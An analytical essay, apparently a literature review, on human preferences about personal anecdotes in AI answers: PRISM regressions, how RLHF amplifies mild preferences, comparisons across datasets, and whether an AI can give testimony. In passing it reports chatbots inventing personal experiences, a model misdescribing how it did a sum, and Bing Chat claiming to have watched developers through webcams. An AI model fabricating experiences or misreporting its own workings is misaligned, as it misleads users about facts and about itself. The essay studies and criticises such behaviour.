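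Participants received no guidelines on what makes a good answer. The models, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, were told to keep to 50 words, partly to reduce the influence of length on the ratings. A two-sentence anecdote can take up half of an answer that short, and someone who resented it there might have been happy to read it in a 400-word answer.

People also disagreed a great deal about what they liked. Eight participants typed "hello" and got the same polite reply, but their scores for it ranged from 21 to 100. In the few cases where different people rated the same answer to the same prompt, the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. When one person received the same answer twice, the gap was only about 6 points. So most of the disagreement reflects differences between people, either in taste or in how they use a slider, and any average preference hides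 a lot of variety.

### How to read the coefficient

Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed 7,960 English conversations by 1,394 people. They used Perspective to score each answer for toxicity and the bridging attributes. The scores for reasoning and nuance were so strongly correlated (about 0.9) that the researchers multiplied them into a single variable.

They then used a regression to predict which of the two to four answers a participant saw would get the highest rating. It accounted for differences between people and between conversations, and for some models being better liked than others. Without that last adjustment, a poor model that often invented stories could make stories look unpopular when people were objecting to its mistakes.

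The coefficient for personal story was −0.441. In this kind of regression, a coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds, so the odds are multiplied by exp(−0.441), or about 0.64. If two answers have the same scores on everything else, the odds of coming top for an answer that certainly contains a personal story are 0.64 times the odds for one that certainly doesn't.

If four answers are equally good, each has a 25% chance of coming top, or odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 0.64 lowers the chance to about 18%, which is less than a 36% drop. The combined variable for reasoning and nuance had a coefficient of 1.036, so moving it from 0 to 1 would raise the same 25% to about 48%.

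Kyrychenko and colleagues report the effect of a ten-point rise in each attribute's probability, which for stories is a 3.57% fall in the odds. They calculated this by dividing the effect of a rise from 0 to 1 by ten, which is only an approximation because effects on odds multiply rather than add. The exact figure is 1 − exp(−0.0441), or about 4.3%.

The shortcut differs little from the exact figure for stories but a lot for reasoning and nuance, where it gives a rise of 18.18% instead of about 10.9%. The coefficients for stories and for reasoning and nuance differ by a factor of about 2.3, but anyone comparing the published percentages would conclude that reasoning and nuance mattered five times as much as stories.

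The Bayesian analysis produced 4,000 simulated values for the personal-story coefficient, concentrated where the data make them most plausible. All of them were below zero. The paper reports a 95% interval of −0.595 to −0.293, but with a standard error of 0.092, this interval has the width of a 90% one. A true 95% interval would run from about −0.62 to −0.26, which still supports a negative coefficient.

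In controversy-guided conversations, the coefficient was −0.705, which cuts the odds roughly in half. It is tempting to conclude that people especially dislike an AI's stories on divisive subjects, but the evidence for this is weak. The coefficient for unguided conversations was −0.485, and the gap between the two is slightly smaller than its own standard error. (The coefficient for all conversations together is also closer to zero than those for the three types taken separately, so it isn't a simple average of them.)

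PRISM's participants welcomed stories no more on controversial subjects than on others. Kubin and colleagues had found that personal experiences won an opponent more respect than facts did, and that this advantage was largest in moral disagreements. The two results are compatible because a chatbot is seldom the user's opponent, and PRISM's participants were rating an answer, whereas Kubin's were judging a person. The advantage people get from telling stories may not carry over to a machine.

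Kyrychenko and colleagues also predicted the logarithm of the rating itself. Personal story had a coefficient of −0.650, and exp(−0.650) is about 0.52, so an answer that would otherwise score 60 would be expected to score about 31. This looks much worse than the first result, but a few people who pushed the slider down to "Terrible" could have a large influence on it, because the logarithm treats a drop from 2 to 1 as equal to a drop from 100 to 50.

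Using two measures was still worthwhile because some attributes did well on one and badly on the other. Answers that showed curiosity and answers that were toxic were both more likely to rank first but had lower average ratings. Answers containing personal stories did worse on both measures.

### Who disliked the stories, and who received them

Participants under 45 marked down answers with personal stories more than older participants did. Their extra coefficient on the logarithm of the rating was −0.318, which multiplies the expected rating of a story answer by a further 0.73. About two thirds of PRISM's participants were under 45. If the overall coefficient of −0.650 is roughly an average of the two age groups, older participants also marked down stories, but by less.

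Kyrychenko and colleagues also compared people who thought it important that an AI reflect their values or cultural perspectives with people who didn't. This was a natural place to look for disagreement because opinions on the question varied widely around the middle of the scale. Those who wanted an AI to reflect their values gave relatively less credit for reasoning and nuance and more for curiosity. They marked down personal stories about as much as the others did, with a difference of −0.091 and an interval that includes zero. Differences by gender and ethnicity also fell short of the researchers' threshold.

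When a user's opening prompt scored high for personal story, the models' answers tended to as well, with a coefficient of 0.242. Respectful prompts were an even stronger predictor of storytelling in the answer (0.329), while well-reasoned and nuanced prompts tended to get less storytelling (−0.426). The models also copied other qualities of the prompts, including compassion and toxicity.

A parent who describes a child's allergic reaction on a flight is therefore more likely to get an answer with a story in it than someone who asks for the arguments about peanuts on planes. A developer can't tell from the overall coefficient whether that parent would welcome the story. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that users who wrote toxic prompts rated toxic answers higher than other users did, but they report no similar test for stories. People who have just told a story may like hearing one in return,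 or they may be the most offended when a machine pretends to have been through the same thing.

### What else could explain the result

Length is an obvious possible explanation. Kyrychenko and colleagues do not report controlling for it, and PRISM's participants preferred longer answers despite the 50-word instruction. In an analysis in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, every extra 100 characters was associated with a score about 2.7 points higher.

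*PRISM-X*, a later experiment with some of the same participants, allows a rough comparison between the effects of length and stories. In that experiment, an extra 100 characters in the first reply multiplied the odds of a participant choosing it by 1.57. Since 1.57 times 0.64 is almost exactly 1, an extra 100 characters would roughly offset the effect of a story that is certainly present. If PRISM's answers with stories were typically 100 characters shorter than their rivals, length alone could produce the whole effect. If they were 100 characters longer, people disliked the stories about twice as much as the coefficient suggests. The truth is probably less extreme in either direction, because longer answers have more room for reasoning, and the regression accounted for reasoning.

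It is also uncertain what the classifier, which was designed for human comments, detected in AI answers. Kyrychenko and colleagues do not report checking the high-scoring answers by hand, so a high score could have several causes.

- A model may have invented an experience, as in the "my son" answer about peanuts. This is the case that matters most for the dispute about testimony.
- A user may have asked for fiction. One PRISM participant wanted a story "with a very sad ending", and a short story told by its main character might well score high.
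- The answer may have repeated the user's own experience back to them. This would also make the models appear to mirror storytelling more than they did.
- The answer may have *denied* having any experiences. A sentence like "I don't have personal experiences, but I can explain" is in the first person and mentions experience, and few comments in Jigsaw's training data are likely to have contained one.

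PRISM's participants also disliked disclaimers. Answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" scored 2.3 points lower, with length, formatting and outright refusals held constant. If the classifier mistook many disclaimers for stories, part of the apparent dislike of storytelling would really be annoyance at disclaimers. The penalty for disclaimers is too small to explain all of that dislike, but it complicates the idea that people simply wanted the AI to behave less like a person.

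Some of the prompts are hard for a model to answer well. One participant asked, "Which type of smartphone do you use?" A model has to either make up an answer or give a disclaimer that it has no phone.

The ratings also don't show why people rejected an answer. The same people might have marked down the same anecdote from a human adviser, and PRISM has no human answers for comparison. A better test would give participants pairs of answers that are the same length and differ only in whether they include a story, and would tell some participants that a person wrote both.

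### How a mild dislike could become a near-ban

Suppose that people do dislike personal stories in AI answers, and that a developer uses their ratings to train a model. At the start, 20% of the model's answers contain a personal story. I invented this figure and made it high so that the changes are easy to see. Suppose also that the reward model scores an answer with a story 0.441 lower than an otherwise identical answer without one.

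By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters comparing those two answers would choose the one with the story 39% of the time. That is a mild preference against the story, so one might expect training to reduce storytelling only mildly.

Training doesn't try to reproduce the raters' mixture of choices, however. It tries to raise the reward, and dropping a story always gains 0.441. If nothing else counted, the best policy would be to drop every story. Developers usually restrain the model by subtracting a penalty for moving away from how it answered before, so that training aims for the highest value of:

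average reward − k × distance from the starting model

The number k sets the strength of the restraint. The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. With this measure, the model that achieves the best balance gives each answer a probability that follows a simple rule:

new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(reward / k)

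Answers with and without stories can then be treated as two groups, which gives:

new odds of a story = old odds × exp(−0.441 / k)

This is because, at the best balance, shifting a little more probability away from stories would add as much penalty as reward. Per unit of probability shifted, the reward rises by 0.441 and the penalty rises by k times the amount the log odds have already fallen. The two are equal when the log odds have fallen by 0.441 / k.

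A 20% share corresponds to odds of 0.25. With k = 1, the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.64, or 0.16, a share of about 14%. With k = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(−4.41), or about 0.012, so the odds fall to 0.003 and only 0.3% of answers still contain a story. The table also shows two values of k in between, and the same calculation with the coefficient for controversial conversations.

| k | Share of answers with stories, starting from 20% (gap of −0.441) | Same, for controversial conversations (gap of −0.705) |
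|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.02% |

Dividing by 0.1 is the same as multiplying by ten, so setting k to 0.1 has the effect of applying the factor of 0.64 ten times. Training amplifies any consistent preference in the same way, however slight. In this example, raters choose the story in 39 out of 100 comparisons, but the trained model tells a story in only about one of every 330 answers.

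Whether that is a loss depends on what the 39% consists of. If almost everyone is nearly indifferent and chooses a little erratically, few people will miss the stories. If a large minority really likes them, the model no longer gives those people something they want. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices would learn the same gap in both cases.

Errors in the preference grow in the same way. At k = 0.1, the 95% interval for the coefficient, from about −0.62 to −0.26, means that stories remain in anywhere from 0.05% to 1.8% of answers, a more than thirtyfold difference.

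### What the calculation assumes

The example's most doubtful assumption is that the gap is the same for every prompt. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it could learn to penalise an anecdote in reply to a question about tax but accept one in reply to someone describing a bad flight. Stories would then disappear from some kinds of conversation and remain in others. The example also assumes that the two answers are otherwise identical, but a real answer with a story may also be warmer, longer or less accurate.

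Training may also stop well before it reaches the best balance, which would leave more stories than the formula predicts. The effect of k also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward while leaving k at 0.1 would have the same effect as halving k, so a value that is gentle in one system can be severe in another.

Treating −0.441 as a gap in reward is also a simplification. Under the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to several answers, lowering an answer's reward by 0.441 would lower its log-odds of coming top by the same amount if its rivals stayed the same. But Kyrychenko and colleagues compared answers that faced different rivals, and they used a classifier's estimate of whether a story was present. A reward model trained on the same choices might therefore learn a different gap.

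### A model that was actually trained on PRISM

*PRISM-X* used PRISM's ratings to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The training method was direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, and the setting that does the same job as k was 0.5. One version learned from everybody's ratings together, and another also adapted to each individual. In September 2025, 530 of PRISM's original participants compared these two versions with the ordinary model and one that relied on prompting, without knowing which was which.

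People preferred the trained versions. When shown one reply from each of the four versions, they chose the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time, the individually trained one 31.8%, and the ordinary model 22%. Most of the benefit therefore came from tastes that participants shared.

In the worked example, a setting of 0.5 would reduce storytelling from 20% of answers to 9%. The closest thing to storytelling that the researchers measured was "relationship-seeking", which includes behaving as a social peer, claiming shared experiences and building an emotional connection. An AI grader scored the models' side of each conversation for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10.

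Relationship-seeking rose by 0.63 points after training. Participants also rated responses higher when they showed more of this trait, by 1.11 points out of 100 for each additional point, with length and three other traits held constant.

This is easier to reconcile with the coefficient for personal stories alone than with the idea that people dislike a machine that acts like a person and training removes the behaviour. A model can become friendlier without inventing personal experiences, and Kyrychenko and colleagues found that compassionate answers got somewhat higher ratings in the original data. Perhaps participants liked the warmth and disliked the anecdotes, and training increased the warmth while reducing the anecdotes. Claims of shared experience may instead have become more common because they came with a manner that people enjoyed.

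The participants may have changed as well. The share of returning participants who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% in 2023 to 2.1% in 2025. But 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences, so a complete change of taste seems unlikely. The *PRISM-X* conversations are public, and counting the invented experiences in each model's answers would show which explanation is right.

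## Do other preference data and reward models agree?

Other evidence only partly agrees with Kyrychenko and colleagues. People comparing chatbots' answers do seem to prefer a less human tone. But a second analysis of PRISM, which holds length constant, finds no clear dislike of anecdotes, and on Reddit, where people write the answers, readers often vote for answers with anecdotes. There is much less evidence about how reward models score personal stories.

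### Letting a program find the features

Kyrychenko and colleagues chose in advance which qualities to measure. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead used a program to find how the answers in each pair differed, then checked which differences predicted people's choices. They covered seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding.

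An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's, then train a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from just 32 features, using about four for any one pair. This restriction pushes each feature towards something specific, such as one answer using emojis when the other doesn't.

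The features have no names at this stage. To name one, Movva and colleagues gave a language model five pairs in which the feature was strong and asked what distinguished the answers. Another model then applied the resulting description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if those judgments matched its values reasonably well. The last step is a regression for each feature:

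P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × z + c × d)))

Here z is how much more of the feature A has than B, and d is how many more words A has. Including d holds length constant, and b shows how the feature relates to people's choices.

Movva and colleagues convert b into a change in win rate. A result of +10% means that an answer is 10 percentage points more likely to win when it has more of the feature than its rival than when it has less, or about 55% against 45%. Kyrychenko and colleagues' coefficient implied that an answer with a story would win about 39% of comparisons with an otherwise identical answer, which would be roughly −22% on this scale. The two measures aren't quite equivalent, but the conversion gives a rough idea of what an equally strong result would look like.

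### Anecdotes in four datasets

The table paraphrases the features that concern personal experience. HH-RLHF is a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, and Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote.

| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | People | Gives a long, detailed explanation or a personal anecdote | +29% |
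| Reddit | People | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10% |
| Reddit | People | Gives general advice without personal anecdotes | +7% |
| Reddit | People | Leaves out real-world references and personal anecdotes | −3% |
| PRISM | AI models | Uses the first person and shares experiences or opinions | +2% |
| PRISM | AI models | Gives impersonal, practical advice without anecdotes or digressions | −6% |
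| HH-RLHF | AI models | Gives guidance or asks questions instead of sharing opinions or experiences | −3% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI models | States that it is an AI with no personal experiences or opinions | −3% |

Several of these effects could be chance. Testing two dozen features at once will produce some false positives, so Movva and colleagues set a strict threshold. On Reddit, 12 of 25 features pass it, compared with 13 of 23 in PRISM, 15 of 24 in HH-RLHF and only 7 of 22 in Chatbot Arena. The +10% for anecdotes on Reddit is among the five largest effects there. The −6% in PRISM must be close to the threshold, since 14 PRISM features have effects of at least that size and only 13 pass. The +2% in PRISM and both of the −3% results for AI models are best read as no clear effect, because in each of those datasets the features with larger effects are enough to account for all those that pass.

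The Reddit results are mixed. Answers that offered anecdotes or encouragement in place of guidance did better, but so did general advice *without* anecdotes. Both can be true because each feature captures a different contrast between two comments. A reader might prefer a good anecdote to dull instructions but still prefer clear instructions to a rambling anecdote. The +29% result doesn't isolate the effect of anecdotes, because its description groups them with long explanations. It seems fair to conclude that anecdotes often do well on Reddit, which fits the small advantage Quensel and colleagues found on ChangeMyView in their simpler analyses. But the results don't seem to show that adding an anecdote generally improves a comment.

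Movva and colleagues also left out close votes, using only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the losing comment.

In Community Alignment, another of the seven datasets, a search for the word "narrative" would turn up a much larger effect, but it concerns formatting, not stories. Answers in "narrative prose, not lists", meaning paragraphs instead of bullet points, had a win rate 48 points lower.

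Movva and colleagues also compared five datasets by having a language model look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each. Preferences in Reddit and Chatbot Arena tended to be the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. For example, Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it. One of the 12 features was offering "emotional support or personal anecdotes instead of concrete advice". Because it combines emotional support with anecdotes, it can't show whether stories were preferred in any dataset. In PRISM's own list of features, one for generic emotional support, which doesn't mention anecdotes, gained 7%.

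### Why two analyses of PRISM disagree

If Kyrychenko and colleagues are right, answers in PRISM that avoid anecdotes should do better, but Movva and colleagues report that they did slightly worse. The participants and conversations are the same, so the methods must explain the disagreement.

Length is a plausible explanation. Movva and colleagues held it constant, and Kyrychenko and colleagues don't report doing so. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared 29,347 PRISM answers with other answers to the same prompt and found that, of 12 text features, length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100, with the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen held constant. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure anecdotes, so it still isn't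 known whether PRISM's answers with stories were shorter than the rest, as this explanation requires.

The two analyses also measure different things. Jigsaw's classifier estimates whether a reader would see a personal story in a text. The PRISM feature that lost 6% contrasts impersonal advice with "anecdotes or digressions", so the other response might just be chatty, without a personal story. The feature that gained 2% combines experiences with opinions, and PRISM's participants disliked answers that refused to give any opinion on a controversial topic (−14%). They may have rewarded the opinions and been indifferent to the experiences.

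The descriptions are rough. An answer that "avoids first-person opinions" and has a neutral, impersonal tone gained 5%, while one that "avoids personal opinions" and has a neutral, informational tone lost 8%. These features must capture different things in the texts, but the difference isn't clear from the wording. Movva and colleagues advise treating a description as a starting point and looking at the answers themselves.

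Another difference is that Kyrychenko and colleagues allowed for some models being better liked than others, whereas Movva and colleagues controlled only for length. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the model and the answer's position on the screen together accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all 12 text features raised this only to 25.6%. So if the better-liked models wrote more anecdotes, anecdotes would look popular in an analysis that ignored which model wrote them.

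The bias could also go the other way, because some of PRISM's weaker models appear to have invented personal experiences. When a participant asked about the legalisation of weed, one of these models replied, "in Colorado over 2 years ago I'm feeling nostalgic here". The participant preferred another model's answer, which began by saying that legalisation is much debated. The losing answer was barely coherent, so this choice is weak evidence of a dislike of personal stories.

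Movva and colleagues also compared only the top-rated answer with the bottom-rated one, while Kyrychenko and colleagues examined which of up to four answers ranked first. Bottom-rated answers are often outright failures. The largest effect among PRISM's features, +44%, is for giving an informative answer of several sentences instead of refusing or just acknowledging the question.

Two other explanations work less well. One is that people like stories from people and dislike them from machines. That might explain why Reddit differs from PRISM, but it can't explain a disagreement between two analyses of PRISM. The other is that people welcome anecdotes when they want advice but not when they are discussing a controversy. The feature that lost 6% does concern advice, so this is possible, but Kyrychenko and colleagues found a negative coefficient in unguided conversations too. Chen and colleagues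 found that conversation type changes what people reward. In controversial conversations, people rewarded length more and penalized refusals and AI disclaimers less. Somebody would have to run the same kind of test for anecdotes.

Length and the mixed descriptions seem the most likely of these explanations. Either way, the size of Kyrychenko and colleagues' result now looks doubtful, because an effect equivalent to −22% would be among the strongest in PRISM, and a method designed to detect consistent differences between answers should have picked up at least some of it.

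### Do people want an AI to sound human?

An answer can sound human without telling a story, and dislike of a human tone might explain part of any dislike of stories. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measure tone with GPT-2, an early language model that can estimate how likely any piece of text is. They calculate how likely the answer would be after the words "He said" or "She said", and how likely it would be after "It said":

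human-like tone = log(P(answer after "He said" or "She said") / P(answer after "It said"))

The score is positive for "Hello!", because people are more likely than objects to say it, and negative for a piece of computer code. The score uses only the first 300 characters of a text. To check it, four students judged whether texts seemed to come from something human-like, and their judgments matched the scores fairly well.

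Cheng and colleagues then scored more than 400,000 examples, mostly from five preference datasets, which included PRISM, HH-RLHF, conversations from Chatbot Arena and the Reddit comments that Movva and colleagues used. In all five, the preferred answers had a less human-like tone on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, where preferred answers were about 4% less human-like. Greetings were the only topic in PRISM where the preferred answers were more human-like, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. In the Chatbot Arena conversations, people preferred the less human-like tone even when they had asked for life advice.

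This supports Kyrychenko and colleagues, since "I" is one of the features most closely associated with a high score, and it is hard to tell a personal story without it. But the Reddit result is a reason for caution, because the preferred comments there sounded *less* human on this measure, even though people wrote all of them and anecdotes often did well. Human-like tone and storytelling therefore can't be the same thing.

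Length may be partly responsible again. Cheng and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt but didn't hold length constant, and they report that longer texts tend to score as less human-like, so a preference for longer answers would look like a preference for less human-like ones. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which ranks the traits that raters encourage, PRISM's participants rewarded verbosity most and formal language next. They also rewarded empathy and a friendly tone, but slightly discouraged casual language. This suggests they wanted the AI to be courteous and kind but not overly familiar.

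Cheng and colleagues also trained a small model to sound less human, then asked 492 Americans to compare its answers with the original model's. Participants preferred the less human version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. On prompts from PRISM, the figures were 44% and 35%.

The participants' comments are more informative. Many found the less human answers shorter and more to the point. Others objected to pretence. One, reading advice on how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, disliked the original's "I'm so sorry" because AIs "do not feel things". Another complained of models that "pretend to care about things they can't physically care about". Cheng and colleagues say such language can be misleading or deceptive. The objections to pretence that they quote are all about feigned feelings. None is about an invented experience,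 though one might expect that to annoy the same people more. Some participants liked the original for being "more human and friendly".

Another version, trained for comparison on 500 preference pairs chosen at random without regard to tone, also sounded less human. *PRISM-X* found that relationship-seeking increased after training on PRISM, so the two experiments appear to disagree. But they used different pairs, models and measures, and an AI can build a relationship with a user by asking questions, without sounding much like a particular person.

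### What people asked for in their own words

Before talking to any models, PRISM's participants wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) coded all 1,500 of these statements in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. The most common request by far was truthfulness, made by 49% of participants. Only 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of those, 57% wanted a human-like AI, 33% rejected the idea and 10% had mixed feelings.

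Some of those in favour knew the AI's empathy would not be real. One wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way", and another wanted the AI to create an illusion of empathy. Opponents asked it to keep its distance, and at least one called a human-sounding AI "very creepy". *PRISM-X* also found a distinct cluster of stated preferences about AI identity, particularly about not pretending to be a person.

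Some respondents attached conditions to their wishes. One wanted an AI that "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". The survey had invited people to describe how the AI should adapt to different contexts, so it's hard to know how many would have mentioned conditions unprompted. People can't express such conditions by choosing between two answers. If someone enjoys an invented anecdote on request but hates one in reply to a question about tax, their choice will count for or against stories depending on which prompt they typed.

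These figures are also approximate. Two people who independently coded the same sample agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The statements record what came to mind first, so the 85% who didn't mention human-likeness may have strong feelings about it that they would notice only if a chatbot talked about having had a childhood.

Stated wishes don't reliably predict ratings either. Chen and colleagues found that people who gave an attribute high priority, such as factuality or creativity, did not on average give more credit to text features designed to represent it. They did give higher ratings to models that *other* participants thought were strong on that attribute, so their priorities had some meaning, but those priorities didn't correspond to things a program can easily count. Requests about length were an exception. People who had asked for shorter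 answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones. By analogy, a complaint about a particular anecdote might predict someone's ratings better than a general view on whether AI should seem human.

### Testing reward models directly

The evidence so far concerns what people choose, but a reward model trained on those choices may learn something slightly different, because it picks up anything that predicts them. In Community Alignment, for example, Movva and colleagues found that answers mentioning environmental sustainability lost 34%. Most of the raters were politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely reason. The answers brought up sustainability when people had asked for things like outfit ideas or help with a website. A reward model could learn from this to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in answers about the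 environment. It could make the same mistake with anecdotes if most of those in its training data were irrelevant.

To find out, a researcher could score the same answer with and without an anecdote. For example, they could add two sentences about "my son" to the answer about peanuts on planes, then compare its score with that of a version containing two impersonal sentences of the same length. The Bradley–Terry formula would convert the difference in scores into a predicted win rate. Repeating this over a few hundred prompts would show whether the penalty depends on the subject, and changing "my son" to "one parent" would show whether it depends on the first person. None of the studies discussed here did this; they analyse the data that reward models learn from, or test reward models on something else.

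Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, came closest in method. They had ten publicly available reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one, and each model had up to 256,000 to score. Of two models from the same developer, one scored "love" highest and the other "freedom", and their lowest-scoring answers differed even more. Some of the variation came from the language models the reward models were built on.

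A one-word answer can't contain an anecdote, so this isn't evidence about stories as such. But it does mean that you wouldn't learn much about other reward models by testing just one. That model might penalize the phrase "my son" when another that scores just as well overall doesn't.

The standard tests may even hide the problem. Researchers commonly compare reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Cheng and colleagues noticed that in one of its mathematical parts, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. A reward model could score well there by penalizing the first person, without assessing the mathematics. But in the part on ordinary chat, the right answers sound more human than the wrong ones. A developer who chooses a reward model by its total score therefore can't tell whether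 it penalizes or favors human-sounding answers.

Tests on fiction don't fill the gap. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick, from four stories written for the same premise, the one that people and other models had judged best. The best existing model, GPT-4o acting as a judge, was right 66.3% of the time, and the best existing dedicated reward model 49.7%, where guessing would give 25%. The criteria were coherence, creativity, characterisation, fluency and relevance, and there was no reason to include truth when the task was to write fiction. A reward model could therefore excel at this test and still have no sensible way of scoring an AI's answer about allergies that mentions "my son".

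### When a developer mixes the data

Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one model. Movva and colleagues warn that opposite preferences may then cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways, because the usual training method doesn't represent disagreement.

A rough calculation shows how the mixture of preference data could affect the reward for stories. Suppose the answer with a story wins 55% of the time in one set of pairs, resembling Reddit, and 39% in another, resembling Kyrychenko and colleagues' result. If a developer uses equal numbers of each, the overall win rate is about 47%. For a reward model that treats stories the same way everywhere, the best-fitting difference in reward between answers with and without a story is then ln(0.47 / 0.53), or about −0.12.

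In the earlier training example, a model began with stories in 20% of its answers, and training with k at 0.1 reduced that share to 0.3%. Under the same assumptions, the equal mixture would reduce it to about 7%, while the Reddit-like pairs alone would raise it to about 65%. A mixture with roughly 69% Reddit-like pairs would leave it unchanged. Developers usually choose such proportions to improve benchmark scores, and probably few of them consider the effect on anecdotes.

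Instead of averaging the two, a real reward model might learn that stories are good in casual writing and bad in formal writing. That would be an improvement if it matched what users want in each setting. But a language model can change its style during training, and if casual answers with stories score best, it may drift towards sounding like a Reddit comment.

Developers can also edit the preference data. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's users often voted for harmful answers over refusals. A reward model trained on their votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of test cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. After they reversed the labels on 1,000 of the clearest examples, the figure rose to 46.2%, with no loss on other tests. The same technique could presumably make a reward model favor or disfavor anecdotes, though a developer would first have to decide which labels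 were wrong.

That decision is particularly awkward with Reddit data, because readers voted for comments by people, most of whom had presumably been through what they described. The reward model learns only from the words, so a chatbot that later writes the same sentences about a flight and a wheezing child gets whatever credit readers gave the parent.

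## Can an AI give testimony?

Young and Sanders argued that a story is worth hearing because the teller has lived through something the listeners haven't. They took for granted that the teller really had the experience, as the cleaner did when she tells the council about walking home in the dark. A language model that writes "when I lost my job" has never had a job, so the sentence doesn't report a real event, though it may resemble what thousands of people have gone through.

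That rules out testimony in the sense used in this dispute, a first-person report of experience. In the broader philosophical sense, any assertion to a hearer counts, so a chatbot that gives a library's opening hours may be testifying. The story about the job lacks several things listeners normally rely on, though a machine might be able to supply them on one subject.

### What listeners rely on

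A sincere speaker believes what she says. If the cleaner invents the van, her words conflict with what she remembers. When a language model tells a story about losing a job, it has no memory of the event for the story to match or contradict, so the story isn't quite a lie in the ordinary sense. This is a weak defence, since the reader may still believe something false.

The cleaner is also accountable. The philosopher Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that telling someone something differs from giving them evidence, because the teller takes responsibility for the truth of what they say. If the councillors discover that there was no van, they can blame her for the false story. When a chatbot's story turns out to be false, people can blame the developer for a faulty product, but the developer never vouched for the story.

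Philosophers disagree about how much reason listeners need before they believe someone. Elizabeth Fricker argues in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that listeners must keep assessing whether the speaker is sincere and competent. Tyler Burge argues in *Content Preservation* (1993) that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. On both views, a reader who knows that a language model wrote the story has a decisive reason to doubt that the writer ever lost a job. The views differ more when the reader doesn't know this. On Burge's view, someone who finds the story under an ordinary username may be reasonable in believing it.

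If a chatbot has usually been right about a subject such as housing benefit, people have reason to believe its next answer on that subject, but that record doesn't make the chatbot any more likely to have once needed the benefit itself.

A defender could reply that the story isn't wholly invented. Models learn from many accounts by people who lost their jobs, so a model's version might be something like an average of them. It might even be more typical than one volunteer's story, which would partly answer Miller. But readers can't tell which details are typical and which are embellishment, and if they ask what happened next, the model will have to invent that too. If a model has learned something about unemployment, it can write "people who lose their jobs often describe…", which conveys the information without falsely claiming the experience.

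### Reports about the machine itself

Suppose an AI agent writes, "I opened the council's budget page but couldn't load last year's figures." This time the sentence describes a real event that the system took part in, and the system's operator can check it against the logs.

Reports about a model's inner workings are harder to check. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan propose that a report is introspective in a minimal sense if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. They think one model's account of how it wrote a poem was probably an imitation of what human writers say about their work. They are more willing to accept as introspective a model's correct judgment of whether its "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low.

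Models can also be wrong about themselves. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to at school. Some earlier self-reports were stranger. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 395 examples of chatbot output that people had described as human-like or harmful. In one, Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote that it had watched developers through their webcams "a few times, when I was curious or bored".

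An AI might give testimony about its own operation, but for now people should trust that testimony mainly where they can check it. If a town used an AI system to decide who gets a bed in a homeless shelter, an accurate report of how the system had ranked people would be very useful at a public meeting, though it wouldn't describe what a night in the shelter is like.

### Four answers about a shelter

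Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should our town close its shelter?" There are at least four ways to bring a story into the answer.

The chatbot could invent a memory: "When I lost my job, I spent eleven nights in a place like yours, and a caseworker there found me a room. Please don't close it." This would be dishonest, and it would give the user no evidence about what caseworkers at this shelter do. Dryzek had no reason to add a test for whether the speaker has any life experience, so the story would still pass both of his tests. It coerces nobody and clearly bears on other people's lives.

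An AI could instead describe a real person's published account. George Orwell's *Down and Out in Paris and London* (1933) describes the casual wards that gave homeless men in England a bed for the night. Men could not return to the same ward within the month, so they had to keep walking to the next one. This answer is honest if the book really contains the account, which the user can check. Checking is worthwhile because language models sometimes invent sources. The account raises the question of where people will go if the town's shelter closes. But Orwell described rules from about ninety years ago, and he later admitted to rearranging some of the events.

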